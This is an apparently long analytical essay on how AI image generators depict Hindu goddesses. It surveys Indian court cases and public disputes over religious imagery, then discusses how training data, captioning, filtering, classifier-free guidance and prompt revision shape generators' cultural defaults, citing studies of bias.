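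The court did so on 8 May 2008. In *Maqbool Fida Husain vs Raj Kumar Pandey*, Kaul (2008) explained that a picture is obscene in Indian law if it is lascivious, appeals to prurient interest, or tends to deprave and corrupt the people likely to see it. A picture is not obscene just because it disgusts or offends them. He found that the painting was more likely to move a viewer to tears or silence than to lust. He also rejected the charge that Husain had deliberately wounded religious feelings, because Bharat Mata represents a nation and is not a specifically religious figure.

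Kaul used temple sculpture mainly as background. Near the start of his judgment he listed the erotic couples carved at Khajuraho, Konarak and other temples, and towards the end he wrote that Indian art "has always celebrated the female form" and deplored a new puritanism. Husain's lawyers had also submitted older and more graphic pictures of Hindu deities. But when Kaul applied the legal test, he relied on the woman's pose, her surroundings and the painting's artistic quality, so the painting would probably have passed even if Khajuraho had no nude sculptures.

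The test requires judges to consider "contemporary mores and national standards" and to imagine an ordinary person of common sense, not a hypersensitive one. Kaul had no survey of such people, and the complainants' lawyers gave no figures when they spoke of the hurt feelings of millions of Indians. Kaul allowed that an artist who wanted to show India as a woman might more appropriately have draped her in a sari or a flowing cloth, but he said that this was no reason to prosecute. So even a judge who sided with Husain recognised that many people would expect the figure to be covered.

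Kaul did not rule on Husain's pictures of Hindu deities, although ThePrint's account gives the impression that the judgment vindicated them. He wrote that these paintings were not before him, that commenting on them would prejudge them, and that anyone they aggrieved had other legal remedies. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a nude image of Saraswati is lawful in India, and even weaker evidence about whether the image is acceptable.

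Husain had been living in Dubai since 2006. Rediff (2011) describes daily threats to his life and a state that could not guarantee his protection, but his critics said he had left to avoid the courts. Kaul ended the judgment by hoping that "a painter at 90" could be at home with his canvas. ThePrint reports that the Supreme Court backed the ruling, but this did not make it safe for Husain to return, or at least did not persuade him that it was, and he remained abroad until his death in 2011.

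### The argument from temple carvings

Husain's defenders often argue that because Hindu sculptors showed goddesses unclothed for centuries, a modern artist who does the same can't be insulting the religion. Depictions of Saraswati from the twelfth and thirteenth centuries generally do show her bare-chested except for jewellery, though Harper's Bazaar India overstates the pattern by claiming that all of them do. Defenders of the nude have also cited precedents from outside Hindu art. When police removed two paintings of nude lovers from Akbar Padamsee's first solo show in Mumbai in the 1950s, his lawyer successfully compared them to the Venus de Milo.

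The argument is a good answer to the claim that Hindus have never shown a goddess this way, but it doesn't establish that Hindus accept such pictures now. A carving from 1150 is evidence of what people accepted then, and a community's views can change. Inferring current norms from the carving would repeat the error of an image model that reproduces outdated ones.

Objectors reply that a temple carving and a modern drawing differ in purpose and authority. The carving belongs to a place of worship and follows rules its sculptor did not invent, while the drawing expresses one person's ideas and may end up in an auction. Indian obscenity law makes a similar distinction. Kaul explains that it exempts images in temples and ancient monuments, and anything people keep or use in good faith for religious purposes. But it also exempts pictures whose publication serves the public good in the interest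 of art.

A worshipper might reasonably accept one image and reject another that looks much the same because they differ in purpose. The difference in authority is less clear, since the carvings served royal ambition as well as worship, and few worshippers today could say which treatise a given figure follows.

A column in the weekly *Organiser* two weeks after the judgment, reproduced in Sandhya Jain Archive's *Husain has hurt Hindu sentiments*, argues at length against Husain without discussing temple carvings. Its main charge is that a member of another faith treated powerful Hindu symbols with contempt. The columnist does not object to every Muslim who handles Hindu subjects, and praises Rahi Masoom Raza, who wrote the screenplay of a television *Mahabharata*, for his respect. She also objects to particular pictures, the most controversial of which showed a naked Sita clinging to Hanuman's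 tail. In the *Ramayana*, Sita refuses Hanuman's offer of rescue because no man but her husband may touch her. The columnist writes that Durga and Parvati appear in postures too obscene to be art. She wants judges to look at clear copies of the goddess paintings and explain how each one honours its subject.

Only some of these objections would apply to an AI-generated picture. A faithful imitation of a medieval Saraswati would not contradict a sacred story, and a worshipper could hardly accuse the software of contempt for a religion. But a picture generated on a phone for a greeting card is not meant for a temple, so the objection about purpose applies to it as much as it did to Husain's work. An objector could consistently revere a carving and dislike an exact copy of it on a greeting card.

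### A cartoon Jagannath

In July 2026 the Supreme Court heard a dispute about an animated children's film, *Mahaprabhu Jagannath*. Jagannath is a form of Vishnu whose main temple is at Puri in the eastern state of Odisha. On 17 July the court allowed the film to open across India from 28 July, after the god's annual chariot festival. The film board had already cleared it, and a web series with the same material was on YouTube.

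The Odisha government and the temple's administration asked the court to change its order. Deccan Chronicle's *SC Refuses to Stay Release of Lord Jagannath Animated Film* (2026) also mentions an individual devotee among the applicants. According to Yadav's *Will devotion for Lord Jagannath diminish?*, the applicants' lawyer complained that the film showed the god as a cartoon. Justice B. V. Nagarathna answered that releasing the film for children would not diminish devotion to Jagannath and that "animation will appeal more".

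The Pioneer's *Creativity can’t be curbed, SC says while backing film* (2026) gives the fullest account of the next day's hearing. The lawyer said that religious leaders, temple representatives, officials and technical experts had attended a special screening, where people objected to the animation and to alleged departures from scripture. The producers' lawyer replied with minutes of a temple committee meeting, which he said called the film a laudable effort. If both were right, people connected with the same temple disagreed about the film. The court dismissed the applications and left any cuts to the filmmakers' conscience.

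Nagarathna warned that if the court gave way to the sensitivities of "two-three people" it might have to ban all art about Hindu gods, according to Yadav, in *Can't sit in judgment over art*. She added that every place has its own retelling of the *Ramayana*. Bakshi (2026), in *You Want Us To Say No Films Can Be Made*, notes that the court also gave weight to the film's young audience. The figure of two or three people is no more reliable than the complainants' claim of millions in the Husain case. A state government and the managers of a major temple had applied, and they may have spoken for many devotees or for few. The court did not need to know which to decide whether the film could be shown.

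### Durga's eleventh arm

On 7 September 2026 the government of West Bengal advertised a planning meeting for Durga Puja, the state's largest festival. The advertisement showed Durga with eleven arms instead of ten. Chowdhuri (2026), in *WB Govt Ad Shows Goddess Durga With 11 Hands, CM Apologises*, counted five hands on her left, four on her right and two in the middle holding a trident. The extra hand carried an indistinct object.

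The chief minister, Suvendu Adhikari, apologised the same day for a "defective advertisement". The Siasat Daily's *Suvendu apologises over 'distorted' Durga image in govt ad* (2026) quotes an opposition politician, Kunal Ghosh, who wrote that Durga is traditionally ten-armed and that "according to the scriptures, one hand needs to be removed". It also reports that the state president of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party in power, blamed the agency that designed the advertisement. In a post quoted in The New Indian Express' *TMC slams Bengal govt over ‘11-armed’ Durga image in ad* (2026), Ghosh wrote that when someone erased the eleventh arm from the picture on the stage, Durga's conch disappeared as well.

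There is no good evidence that AI made the picture, although an extra arm holding something unrecognisable looks like a typical image generator mistake. Neither the politicians nor the reporters in these accounts mention AI, and a hurried designer who combined two drawings could have made the same mistake. The label "AI-generated image" in Outlook India's *From Unusual Durga To Missing State Imagery* (2026) refers to the magazine's own illustration, not to the disputed picture.

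This dispute is stronger evidence of a norm than the Husain case, because the people at fault agreed with their critics. Opposition parties had every reason to exaggerate the insult, but the government could have defended the picture or ignored the complaint, and it did neither. A month later, the BJP faced similar embarrassment over a party banner in Kamarhati, near Kolkata, that gave Durga twelve arms and left out her son Kartik (Skanda). The party's own leaders were among those complaining, according to Bartaman Patrika's *মা দুর্গা ‘দ্বাদশভুজা’, পরিবারে ঠাঁই হয়নি কার্তিক ঠাকুরের!* (2026).

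Ten arms is not a rule for every many-armed goddess in India, however. The one in the Ravi Varma Press's *Ashtabhuja Devi* has eight.

### Parvati on Shiva's lap

The November 2026 dispute began on the 16th, when Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition in the lower house of parliament, spoke at the launch of a book by his mother, Sonia Gandhi. He recalled that she used to sit on his father's lap at meals and that as a child he wondered why his friends' mothers did not do the same. BJP politicians and many people online mocked him. The next day he posted a photograph of a twelfth-century carving from the Hoysaleswara temple at Halebidu in Karnataka, in which Parvati sits on Shiva's lap, the Hindi-language news site Pradesh Today reported. He presented his answer as that of "a true Hindu", a phrase Free Press Journal used in its headline, *'As A True Hindu...'*.

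Gandhi was also arguing from precedent, but to defend his parents' behaviour rather than a work of art. The best-known reply came from Swami Paramatmananda Saraswati, the secretary general of a council of Hindu religious leaders. IANS's *Look beyond it shows, understand what it teaches* (2026) reports that he wrote an open letter to Gandhi and his sister Priyanka about the philosophical meaning of the image. Prokerala's *Rahul Gandhi's interpretation of Shiva-Parvati image lacks scriptural context* (2026) carries an interview from the following day, in which he said it was wrong to read the carving as a symbol of love and dating because it expresses the scriptures' teaching about Shiva and his divine energy, Shakti. He argued that if every image of the gods were a model for couples, Gandhi would have to tell men and women to become Ardhanarishvara, the form in which Shiva and Parvati share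 one body, half male and half female.

Gandhi posted a sculpture of Ardhanarishvara around the same day and accused the BJP and its parent organisation, the RSS, of not understanding India's spiritual traditions, according to Amar Ujala's *'धर्म की समझ ही नहीं'* (2026).

The swami defended the carving as profound and never called it indecent or out of date. He objected to what he took Gandhi to mean by it. His position is a counterexample to the idea that Hindus have rejected medieval images as such. He would accept an AI-generated picture of Parvati on Shiva's lap in the Halebidu style if it illustrated an essay on the Upanishads, but probably not if it decorated a Valentine's card.

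### Scripture, custom and feeling

The people who complained in these disputes had several kinds of expectations, and a picture that meets one kind can fail another. A developer might reasonably tell a model to match "community expectations" when it draws a deity, but the resulting picture could still meet only some of them.

Some objectors appeal to scripture. This gives a definite answer when a text describes the scene, as with Sita's refusal to let Hanuman carry her, but often there is no definite answer. The lawyers who opposed Husain quoted a Sanskrit verse that places the motherland above heaven. The verse is a reason to honour Mother India, but it contains no instruction about her clothes. Stories also vary, as Nagarathna pointed out, so a developer would have to choose a version.

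Custom is easier to turn into a rule, and Ghosh could equate it with scripture because he thought both required ten arms. But customs vary by region. A model that gave every many-armed goddess ten arms would satisfy viewers in Kolkata but draw eight-armed goddesses incorrectly. Custom can also conflict with what people feel. Sculptors have shown Parvati on Shiva's lap for many centuries, yet the swami said he was distressed for three days after seeing a politician use such a carving to make a point about his parents.

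How people feel now is the hardest to observe, because disputes are an uneven record of it. All the objectors here complained about pictures they thought showed too much, got something wrong or served the wrong purpose, and none of them went to court because a goddess wore a blouse. A developer who tried only to minimise complaints would therefore cover every goddess, even in pictures of medieval temples, and would have no way of noticing people like the DNA columnist who does not want anyone to drape his goddesses.

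## How training and product design could bring an old convention back

Developers of image generators choose which pictures to collect, which to discard, how to caption the rest and what to do with a user's prompt. They seldom decide how a particular goddess should dress, but each of these choices can shift a model's default output toward the carved Saraswati, who wears only jewellery above the waist, or toward the printed one in a sari. Several developers have published their methods, but they write about image quality and cost rather than iconography, so the effects on Saraswati mostly have to be inferred.

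### Collecting the pictures

Stone outlasts cheap paper, which favours the sculptures, but people's snapshots of prints probably still outnumber the museum photographs.

Some choices about sources reduce the prints' lead over temple sculpture. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes an open corpus of 103.8 million image-text pairs selected from 2.9 billion. About 62% of the final images come from two large web crawls and 18% from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where tourists' pictures of temples are probably easier to find than scans of calendars. The team left out the non-English part of one crawl because they consider translation a more reliable way to cover other languages. Translation may teach a model Hindi words, but the exclusion loses any picture that appears only on Hindi or Bengali pages, and a festival greeting is more likely to be there than a museum bronze. The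 team also removed 2.4 million images that came from a list of websites including the big stock-photo suppliers, which sell modern artwork.

Collection as a whole still probably favours the new convention, though by less than a count of everything online would suggest.

### Writing the captions

Captions from the original web pages favour the old convention, because museums are likelier to name the goddess than people who post snapshots. 

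Most developers now have a vision-language model write new captions, and these models are better at describing what an image shows than at naming it. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes their captions as generally correct but lacking details that require outside knowledge. Qwen-Image's developers kept some website captions because, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), these contain real-world knowledge that machine-written captions often lack, such as the names of plants and cartoon characters.

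When training images are recaptioned, whether a deity's name survives can depend on the instruction given to the captioning model. *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024) prints the instructions its team used. For their main set of a billion captions, they gave the model the web page's title and original caption as a guide, and told it to reuse specific names. For a comparison set of 100 million, they asked only for a description and told the model to leave out anything uncertain. With the first instruction, the new caption for a museum photograph would probably keep the name "Sarasvati". With the second, the model would have to recognise a worn carving from the image alone, and might write only "a stone statue of a woman with four arms". A bright print with a vina and a swan should be easier to identify, so new captions can either preserve the museums' advantage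 or reverse it.

Machine-written captions also tend to mention the medium. *Mage-Flow* (2026), a report on a compact image generator, describes four levels of caption for each picture, one covering style, lighting and viewpoint. If nearly every carving has "stone sculpture" in its caption, the model can learn to draw carvings when a prompt mentions stone. A prompt with only the goddess's name would then match the prints a little better, which favours the new convention.

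### Filtering

Mage-Flow's developers kept 1.3 billion of about 10 billion image-text pairs. One filter removes nearly monochrome images, which could include photographs of grey sandstone, and another removes unnaturally saturated ones, which could include calendar prints. They also remove images in which text covers more than 30% of the area or appears in more than five places, which would exclude many greeting cards and calendar pages. The effects of the two colour filters might cancel out, but the text filter mainly affects modern pictures.

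Removing duplicates probably has a larger effect. Aubin and colleagues computed a numerical fingerprint for each image that changes little when someone crops, flips or recolours it. When two fingerprints were very similar, they kept only one picture, but they kept distinct pictures of related things. This undoes much of the effect of mass printing. If a thousand people uploaded scans of the same print of Saraswati, the corpus would retain one or a few, while a thousand tourists' photographs of one carving, taken from different angles and in different light, could contribute many more. Deduplication therefore favours the old convention, although a redrawn imitation of a print may differ enough to survive.

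Nudity filters work in the opposite direction. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, ran three public classifiers on 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt. They counted every flag as a false alarm because they regard artistic nudity as safe. The most lenient classifier flagged 7.4% of the works and the strictest 35.8%. The strictest flagged older female nudes more often, at 50.8% of those made before 1800 compared with 20.6% of those made since 2000.

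The most lenient classifier, from the dating company Bumble, is also one of the three that Aubin and colleagues used on their corpus. They removed an image if any of the three flagged it, accepting some false alarms to miss less. This removed 1.19 million images, about 1% of the pool at that point. The share of temple sculptures removed could be much higher or close to zero, since WikiArt's nudes are a poor proxy for a Chola bronze and a classifier trained on photographs of skin might ignore stone. But any effect would fall almost entirely on images that follow the old convention, because a goddess in a sari and blouse has no nudity to detect.

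### Training

To train a typical current model, developers mix each image with random noise and have the model estimate the difference between the image and the noise, given the caption. They then adjust the model to make its estimates more accurate. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and uses the model's estimates to turn it into an image step by step. Developers measure accuracy against the training picture, whatever its age, so the model can learn about dates only from the captions and pictures.

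Developers also choose how often each kind of picture appears in training. *Z-Image* (2025), a report on another generator, describes a map of concepts built from Wikipedia's articles and the links between them. The developers dropped rarely linked concepts, gave more weight to those that users often request, and added trending ones that their data lacked. These additions could bring in recent pictures of deities. But if the map has a single entry for Saraswati, raising its weight means the model trains on more carvings and prints in the same proportion as before, which favours neither convention.

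Training on pictures from earlier AI models would reinforce whichever convention those models followed. Such pictures make up about 13% of Aubin and colleagues' corpus. The developers of Qwen-Image and Z-Image tried to exclude them.

### Guidance

A model trained only on captioned images often follows prompts loosely, so most image generators use "classifier-free guidance" when they produce a picture. At each step, the software makes one estimate with the prompt and another without it, then exaggerates the difference. At a guidance strength of 3, for example, it takes three times the first estimate and subtracts twice the second.

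An idealised rule describes the result. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) gives a version of it as an approximation:

weight of an image ∝ p(image) × p(caption given image)^*w*

The first term is how common such an image is in the corpus. The second is how likely such an image is to have the prompt as its caption, and *w* is the strength of guidance. At *w* = 0 the prompt has no effect. At *w* = 1 the rule gives the same proportions as among corpus images with that caption, and higher values favour the images most likely to have it.

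An example with invented numbers shows how this could revive an old convention. Suppose that 30% of the pictures of Saraswati in a corpus are photographs of sculptures and 70% are prints, and that captions name her in 80% of the photographs but only 40% of the prints. At *w* = 1, the sculptures have a weight of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the prints 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so sculpture makes up 46% of the output. At *w* = 3, the weights are 0.3 × 0.8³ = 0.154 and 0.7 × 0.4³ = 0.045, so sculpture's share rises to 77%, although nobody preferred sculpture at any point.

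This happens because the ratio of sculptures to prints in the output is (30/70) × (80/40)^*w*. The difference in numbers counts once, but the difference in captions is multiplied by itself as guidance gets stronger. Changing the assumptions at the earlier stages gives very different results:

| Invented case | Sculpture's share at *w* = 1 | Sculpture's share at *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 46% | 77% |
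| A nudity filter removes half the sculpture photographs | 30% | 63% |
| New captions name the goddess in 80% of both kinds | 30% | 30% |
| New captions name her in 80% of prints and 40% of sculptures | 18% | 5% |

In the second case, sculpture still makes up most of the output at the higher guidance strength, even with a severe filter. In the last case, guidance almost eliminates sculpture. In this model, captions matter more than the number of images, and developers have changed captions more than any other part of the process.

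The rule is only an approximation. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that guidance does not produce images in these proportions. The rule describes finished images, while the software works on noisy ones, and weighting images before adding noise gives a different result from weighting them afterwards. In the paper's example of two groups of data that don't overlap, stronger guidance pushes the output toward the edge of its group that is farthest from the other group, which the paper calls a drift toward "archetypes". The rule predicts no change in this case, because every member of a group already fits its label perfectly.

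For Saraswati, such a drift could favor either the printed or the carved image. The printed Saraswati, with her vina and bird, might be more distinctive, because a carved goddess looks like thousands of other carved figures. But a printed woman in a sari also looks like the ordinary women in millions of photographs, and the carving stands out from those.

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports two effects of guidance, found first in a more realistic mathematical model and then in large image generators. Guidance magnifies the features that distinguish a group of pictures from the average, and it concentrates the output around the single picture the model would produce starting from zero noise. The concentration has a limit, so variety shrinks without disappearing. Whether sculpture or print gains depends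 on which is closer to that picture, and we can't determine this from the captions in the example. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) identifies a term, missing from the standard method, that would push outputs apart and preserve variety.

The example also treats the two groups of pictures as completely separate. A real model can combine them, for instance by drawing a sari on a stone figure, and a real prompt usually contains more than a name. The 77% therefore illustrates how a minority convention could come to dominate and is not an estimate for any product.

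### Ratings and automatic scorers

After the main training, developers tune a model toward pictures that people like. They collect human judgments, train a second model to predict them, and adjust the generator to earn higher predicted scores. Z-Image's developers had people and AI systems check the proposed scores, and human experts corrected the rejected ones. How this tuning affects images of Saraswati depends on the raters. People who grew up with calendar prints may prefer the sari, while people who know India mainly from museums and travel photographs may find a carving more authentic.

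The preference of automatic scorers is easier to measure. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, used DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview to generate pictures of people from 206 countries cooking at home, drinking coffee in a coffee shop, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. One picture per country, activity and model gave 2,060 images. Alsudais labelled them by hand for traditional dress and, in the jogging and soccer pictures, for impractical clothing.

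Traditional dress appeared in 28.4% of the images (31.1% of DALL-E 3's and 25.7% of Gemini's). It was most common in the cooking scenes (44.7%) and least common in the laptop scenes (12.1%). It varied more by region, appearing in 70.4% of the images for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% of those for South Asia. In 15.9% of the sports images, at least one person wore clothes unsuited to the sport.

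Alsudais next had three AI models score how well each picture matched its prompt. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, GPT-4.1 mini gave an average of 80.0 to pictures with traditional dress and 74.4 to the rest. The two older scorers, CLIP and ALIGN, also gave higher scores to traditional dress, by smaller margins. When Alsudais removed the country's name from the text, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini gave higher scores to the pictures without traditional dress, while CLIP still scored those with it slightly higher. The scorers most likely treat such clothes as a sign of the country. Omani dress does make it easier for a viewer to tell that a jogger is from Oman, so the higher scores aren't simply a mistake. But a developer who rewards high scores will get more pictures of people in traditional dress, even when the prompt asks for someone jogging.

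The developers of Z-Image and Qwen-Image both used models of the same general type as CLIP to score how well training images matched their captions, and discarded the poor matches. Alsudais did not test these scoring models, so they may not share the preference.

The study is good evidence that two popular products often add traditional dress when the prompt doesn't mention it. It is weaker evidence of lag, because it has no figures for what people wear. Many women in South Asia cook in a sari or a salwar kameez, and 65% might be too high or about right for some of these activities. Alsudais also made only one image for each combination, although in a check of ten more soccer pictures for one country, nine had the same labels.

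"Traditional" also means something different for a goddess. This study would count a woman in a sari as traditionally dressed, and Ravi Varma's Saraswati wears one. A scorer that favors traditional clothes might rate her above a goddess in jeans, but that wouldn't raise the medieval carving's score relative to the print's.

### Prompt revision

Many commercial products have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the image generator. OpenAI's API returned the rewritten prompts for DALL-E 3, so Alsudais could read them. The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts that led to pictures with traditional dress and 16.6% of the others.

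These figures don't show that the word "traditional" caused the traditional dress in the images. The word appeared in 88% of the revised cooking prompts but only 1% of the laptop prompts, and cooking scenes might contain more traditional dress even without it. The word can also describe something other than clothing, as in one revised prompt that asked for a couple in traditional Saudi attire preparing a traditional Saudi dish.

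Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of prompt rewriting from that of the image model in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. They wrote 280 short prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room", and made versions for 31 combinations of language and place, for a total of 8,960 prompts including the originals. They sent these to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 and measured how far each revised prompt departed in meaning from the revision of the same prompt with no place named. Revisions of prompts about the United States differed least in all three systems, with average distances of 0.21 to 0.31. Revisions of Finnish prompts about Finland differed most, at up to 0.47, followed closely by those for several Middle Eastern and North African contexts.

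A large change can be appropriate, since a living room in Cairo may differ from one in Chicago, so the team also checked whether the systems added the same few words regardless of the subject. For Swiss and Nordic contexts, at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77% to 96% of the revised prompts, so "snow" or "chalet" could appear whatever the subject.

Egypt is the example closest to an abandoned convention. The team lists "pyramid", "sphinx", "pharaonic" and "hieroglyph" among the dominant additions and concludes that the systems conflate the modern country with the time of the pharaohs. When they asked DALL-E 3 for a person doing sports in Egypt, the revised prompt described someone running along the Nile with the pyramids in the background. The conclusion is slightly too strong, because the most distinctive words for Egypt also include "mosque" and "koshary", a popular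 dish, and the pyramids can appear in a present-day scene because they still stand. But a system that adds pharaonic decoration to present-day scenes does use an old style to represent a living country.

To test whether the revised words change the pictures, the team gave original and revised prompts to SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, two open image models that don't rewrite prompts. They kept all other settings the same and had a vision-language model describe the results. This test covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, all in English. With revised prompts, 40.1% of the descriptions of Flux's British pictures included the word "union", as in Union Jack, up from 11.7%. "Desert" rose from 0% to 14.3% in descriptions of its Australian pictures. Only the prompt differed, so the rewriting must have caused these changes, at least in the descriptions. An informal check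 of 150 descriptions from the main study found no invented cultural details.

India was a partial exception. Flux produced bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, so some clichés came from the image model itself. Revising the prompts added others, including marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (patterns made on the floor with coloured powder). With SDXL, revised prompts did not move the Indian pictures significantly further from the neutral ones. Fixing the prompt revision would therefore leave some stereotypes about India in place.

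The causal test did not include Egypt, so the evidence that revision puts pharaohs into Egyptian pictures is less direct. In a smaller follow-up on Switzerland, revision added items such as lederhosen and fondue, beyond the effect of changing the language. Neither this study nor Alsudais's used prompts that named a deity.

The words the systems added for India suggest that revision could favour either convention. "Temple" was among the ten most distinctive added words in DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image, and it might lead an image model toward carved stone. "Sari" was among the ten in all three systems. Adding "sari" to a prompt that named only Saraswati would make the new convention explicit and probably override the image model's default.

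### Safety filters in the finished product

A product can also refuse a prompt or block a picture after generating it. Refusal rates vary by model and by the country in the prompt. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of Urman and colleagues' political prompts about mainland China but fewer than 17% of those about English-speaking countries, while Imagen 4 refused none. Alsudais had to leave out South Sudan, Sudan and Myanmar because OpenAI's system blocked them.

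A nudity filter at this stage would favour the new convention more strongly than one applied to training data. A model can still draw the carvings if half of them are removed from its corpus, but a filter that blocks every bare-breasted figure leaves users with only covered goddesses, whatever the model has learned. The results on European-style nudes make some blocking plausible, though companies may use classifiers other than those Riccio and colleagues tested, and these might allow sculpture.

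Theory alone therefore cannot predict which Saraswati a user will get. Museum captions, deduplication and guidance could make the carved goddess the default even if prints outnumber sculptures. The many recent web images and the nudity filters make this less likely, and new captions or a revised prompt could shift the default either way. In the invented example, a single change in the captions moved sculpture's share from 77% to 5%, so only tests of the generators themselves can show whether their defaults are traditional or modern.

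## Tests of image generators: how far the past is the default

Nobody seems to have tested whether an image generator draws a Hindu goddess in the style of temple sculpture or of prints when the prompt names no period. In related tests, researchers have looked at how traditional generated pictures of India look and how generators handle past centuries and architectural styles. Naming India seems to make pictures look less modern than naming the United States does, but the tests don't show that generators default to the past in general. All of the tests used generators from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

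### Prompts that name no period

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) comes closest to measuring a default. The researchers gave five open image models prompts about China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, on subjects ranging from snacks to religious rituals. Each prompt came in three versions, such as "Traditional house in India, photorealistic", "Modern house in India, photorealistic" and "House in India, photorealistic". Other prompts named no country.

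To score a picture, the researchers used CLIP to turn it into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. They then measured how close it was to a traditional reference point and to a modern one:

score = similarity to the traditional reference − similarity to the modern reference

A positive score means the picture looks more traditional than modern. Stable Diffusion's Indian pictures, for example, averaged 0.84 in similarity to the traditional reference and 0.81 to the modern one, which gives a score of +0.03. Its American pictures averaged 0.73 and 0.79, which gives −0.06.

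| Model | India | United States | No country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| HiDream-I1-Dev | +0.01 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Qwen-Image | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| NextStep-1-Large | +0.03 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

The modern lean for the United States and for prompts with no country was statistically significant in all five models. India's scores were slightly traditional in every model but never significant. The significance test appears to shuffle the country labels within each category, which compares each country with the others rather than with zero. If so, India's pictures didn't stand out from the rest, but they weren't necessarily balanced between old and new. The agreement across models hints at a traditional lean, but the models may have learned from much of the same material, so their scores can't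 be counted as five independent pieces of evidence.

It is also unclear whether the averages cover only the prompts that name no era or also those that ask for a traditional or modern picture. If they cover all three, the traditional and modern pictures would partly cancel each other out and hide a lean in the rest.

A more basic difficulty is that the score is not tied to dates. The reference points seem to be averages of each model's own "traditional" and "modern" pictures. If a model's "modern" pictures showed Indian clothing from thirty years ago, a default picture with the same clothing would score as modern. The score would be even harder to interpret for Saraswati, because a model prompted for a "traditional" picture of her might well produce Ravi Varma's print.

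The subject of the prompt explains much of the variation. Clothing and sport came out modern in all the countries. Houses, landmarks and religious rituals came out traditional for most countries, but often modern for the United States and for prompts that named no country. Of these subjects, ritual is the closest to a picture of a goddess, so this mildly supports the idea that generators make religion look old. But people still perform many old rituals, so a traditional-looking picture of one may be up to date.

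Prompts that didn't name a country produced images very similar to those from prompts that specified the United States. The two sets were almost identical for a bride and groom, a chef or a farmer. This default probably matters less for Saraswati, because her name is already associated with India.

Another study with undated prompts appears to show a much larger gap between countries. In *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, Zhao and Liu (2025) asked GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and Google's Nano Banana for eleven subjects in twelve countries, with prompts such as "women in China". Each model made one picture per subject and country, 396 in all. Four vision-language models rated each picture's modernity from 1 to 5, and two human experts checked 67 of the pictures. Western countries averaged 4.12, and the other countries, including India, averaged 2.67.

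The Western figure is probably wrong. Zhao and Liu also give averages by country on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.53 for the West and 0.42 for the rest. These convert to about 3.1 and 2.7 on the five-point scale, and the difference is not statistically significant.

The gap was larger for festivals, at 3.45 for Western countries and 2.25 for the others. The analysis reports 144 observations, but twelve countries and three generators give only 36 festival pictures. It seems to have counted each picture four times, once for each AI rating, which overstates the certainty of the result. A gap this large would probably still be statistically significant if each picture were counted once. As with rituals, though, a picture of a traditional-looking festival may accurately show how people celebrate it today.

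The study's counts of symbols also don't show whether a given temple or garment belongs to the present. The generators emphasised heritage more for India than for the United States. India's 33 pictures averaged 4.34 cultural symbols, such as ethnic clothing or religious buildings, compared with 1.92 for the United States. Flags and other political symbols averaged 0.12 for India and 1.79 for the United States.

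Prompt revision may help explain why India looks more traditional in some studies than in others. *Exposing Blindspots* ran open models on its own short prompts, whereas commercial products may add words like "temple" and "sari" to a prompt before the image model receives it. Alsudais found traditional dress in 28.4% of pictures from commercial products. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has run the same measure on both kinds of system.

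A user who dislikes a default can ask for changes, but repeated corrections may make the picture worse. *Exposing Blindspots* asked image-editing models five times in a row to make a picture represent a particular subject, era and country. People from each country then rated the results for image quality and cultural representation. The two Indian raters' scores fell by 19% to 31% for four of the models and rose by 1% for the other. (The paper's text gives an average fall of 49.5% for India, but the figures in its table average about 20%.) The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, changed by less than 4%, so a developer who relied on it would hardly notice the decline.

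### Prompts that name a century

In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) tested prompts that state a period. They combined 100 activities, such as listening to music, with the five centuries from the seventeenth to the twenty-first and five decades of the twentieth. Every prompt had the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]". Three open models each made ten pictures per prompt, 30,000 in total.

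They then trained a classifier on works from WikiArt to sort the pictures into drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs, with black-and-white photographs counted separately. It classified about 89% of its test images correctly. For each model and period, they recorded the most common style and its share of the pictures:

| Period in the prompt | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
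|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | Engraving, 93% | Painting, 86% | Painting, 88% |
| 18th century | Engraving, 89% | Painting, 79% | Painting, 84% |
| 19th century | Engraving, 61% | Painting, 64% | Painting, 58% |
| 1910s | Black-and-white photograph, 73% | Black-and-white photograph, 82% | Black-and-white photograph, 75% |
| 21st century | Illustration, 83% | Photograph, 94% | Photograph, 84% |

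No prompt template mentioned a medium, but each of the three models strongly associated the earlier centuries with a particular one. The medium depended on the model, and only SDXL, the oldest, made images of the eighteenth century look like engravings.

Asking for a different style helped only a little. When the researchers told SDXL to make photorealistic pictures and avoid monochrome, 80% of its eighteenth-century pictures were still engravings. For the 1910s, the most common style changed from black-and-white photographs to paintings, which also didn't match the request.

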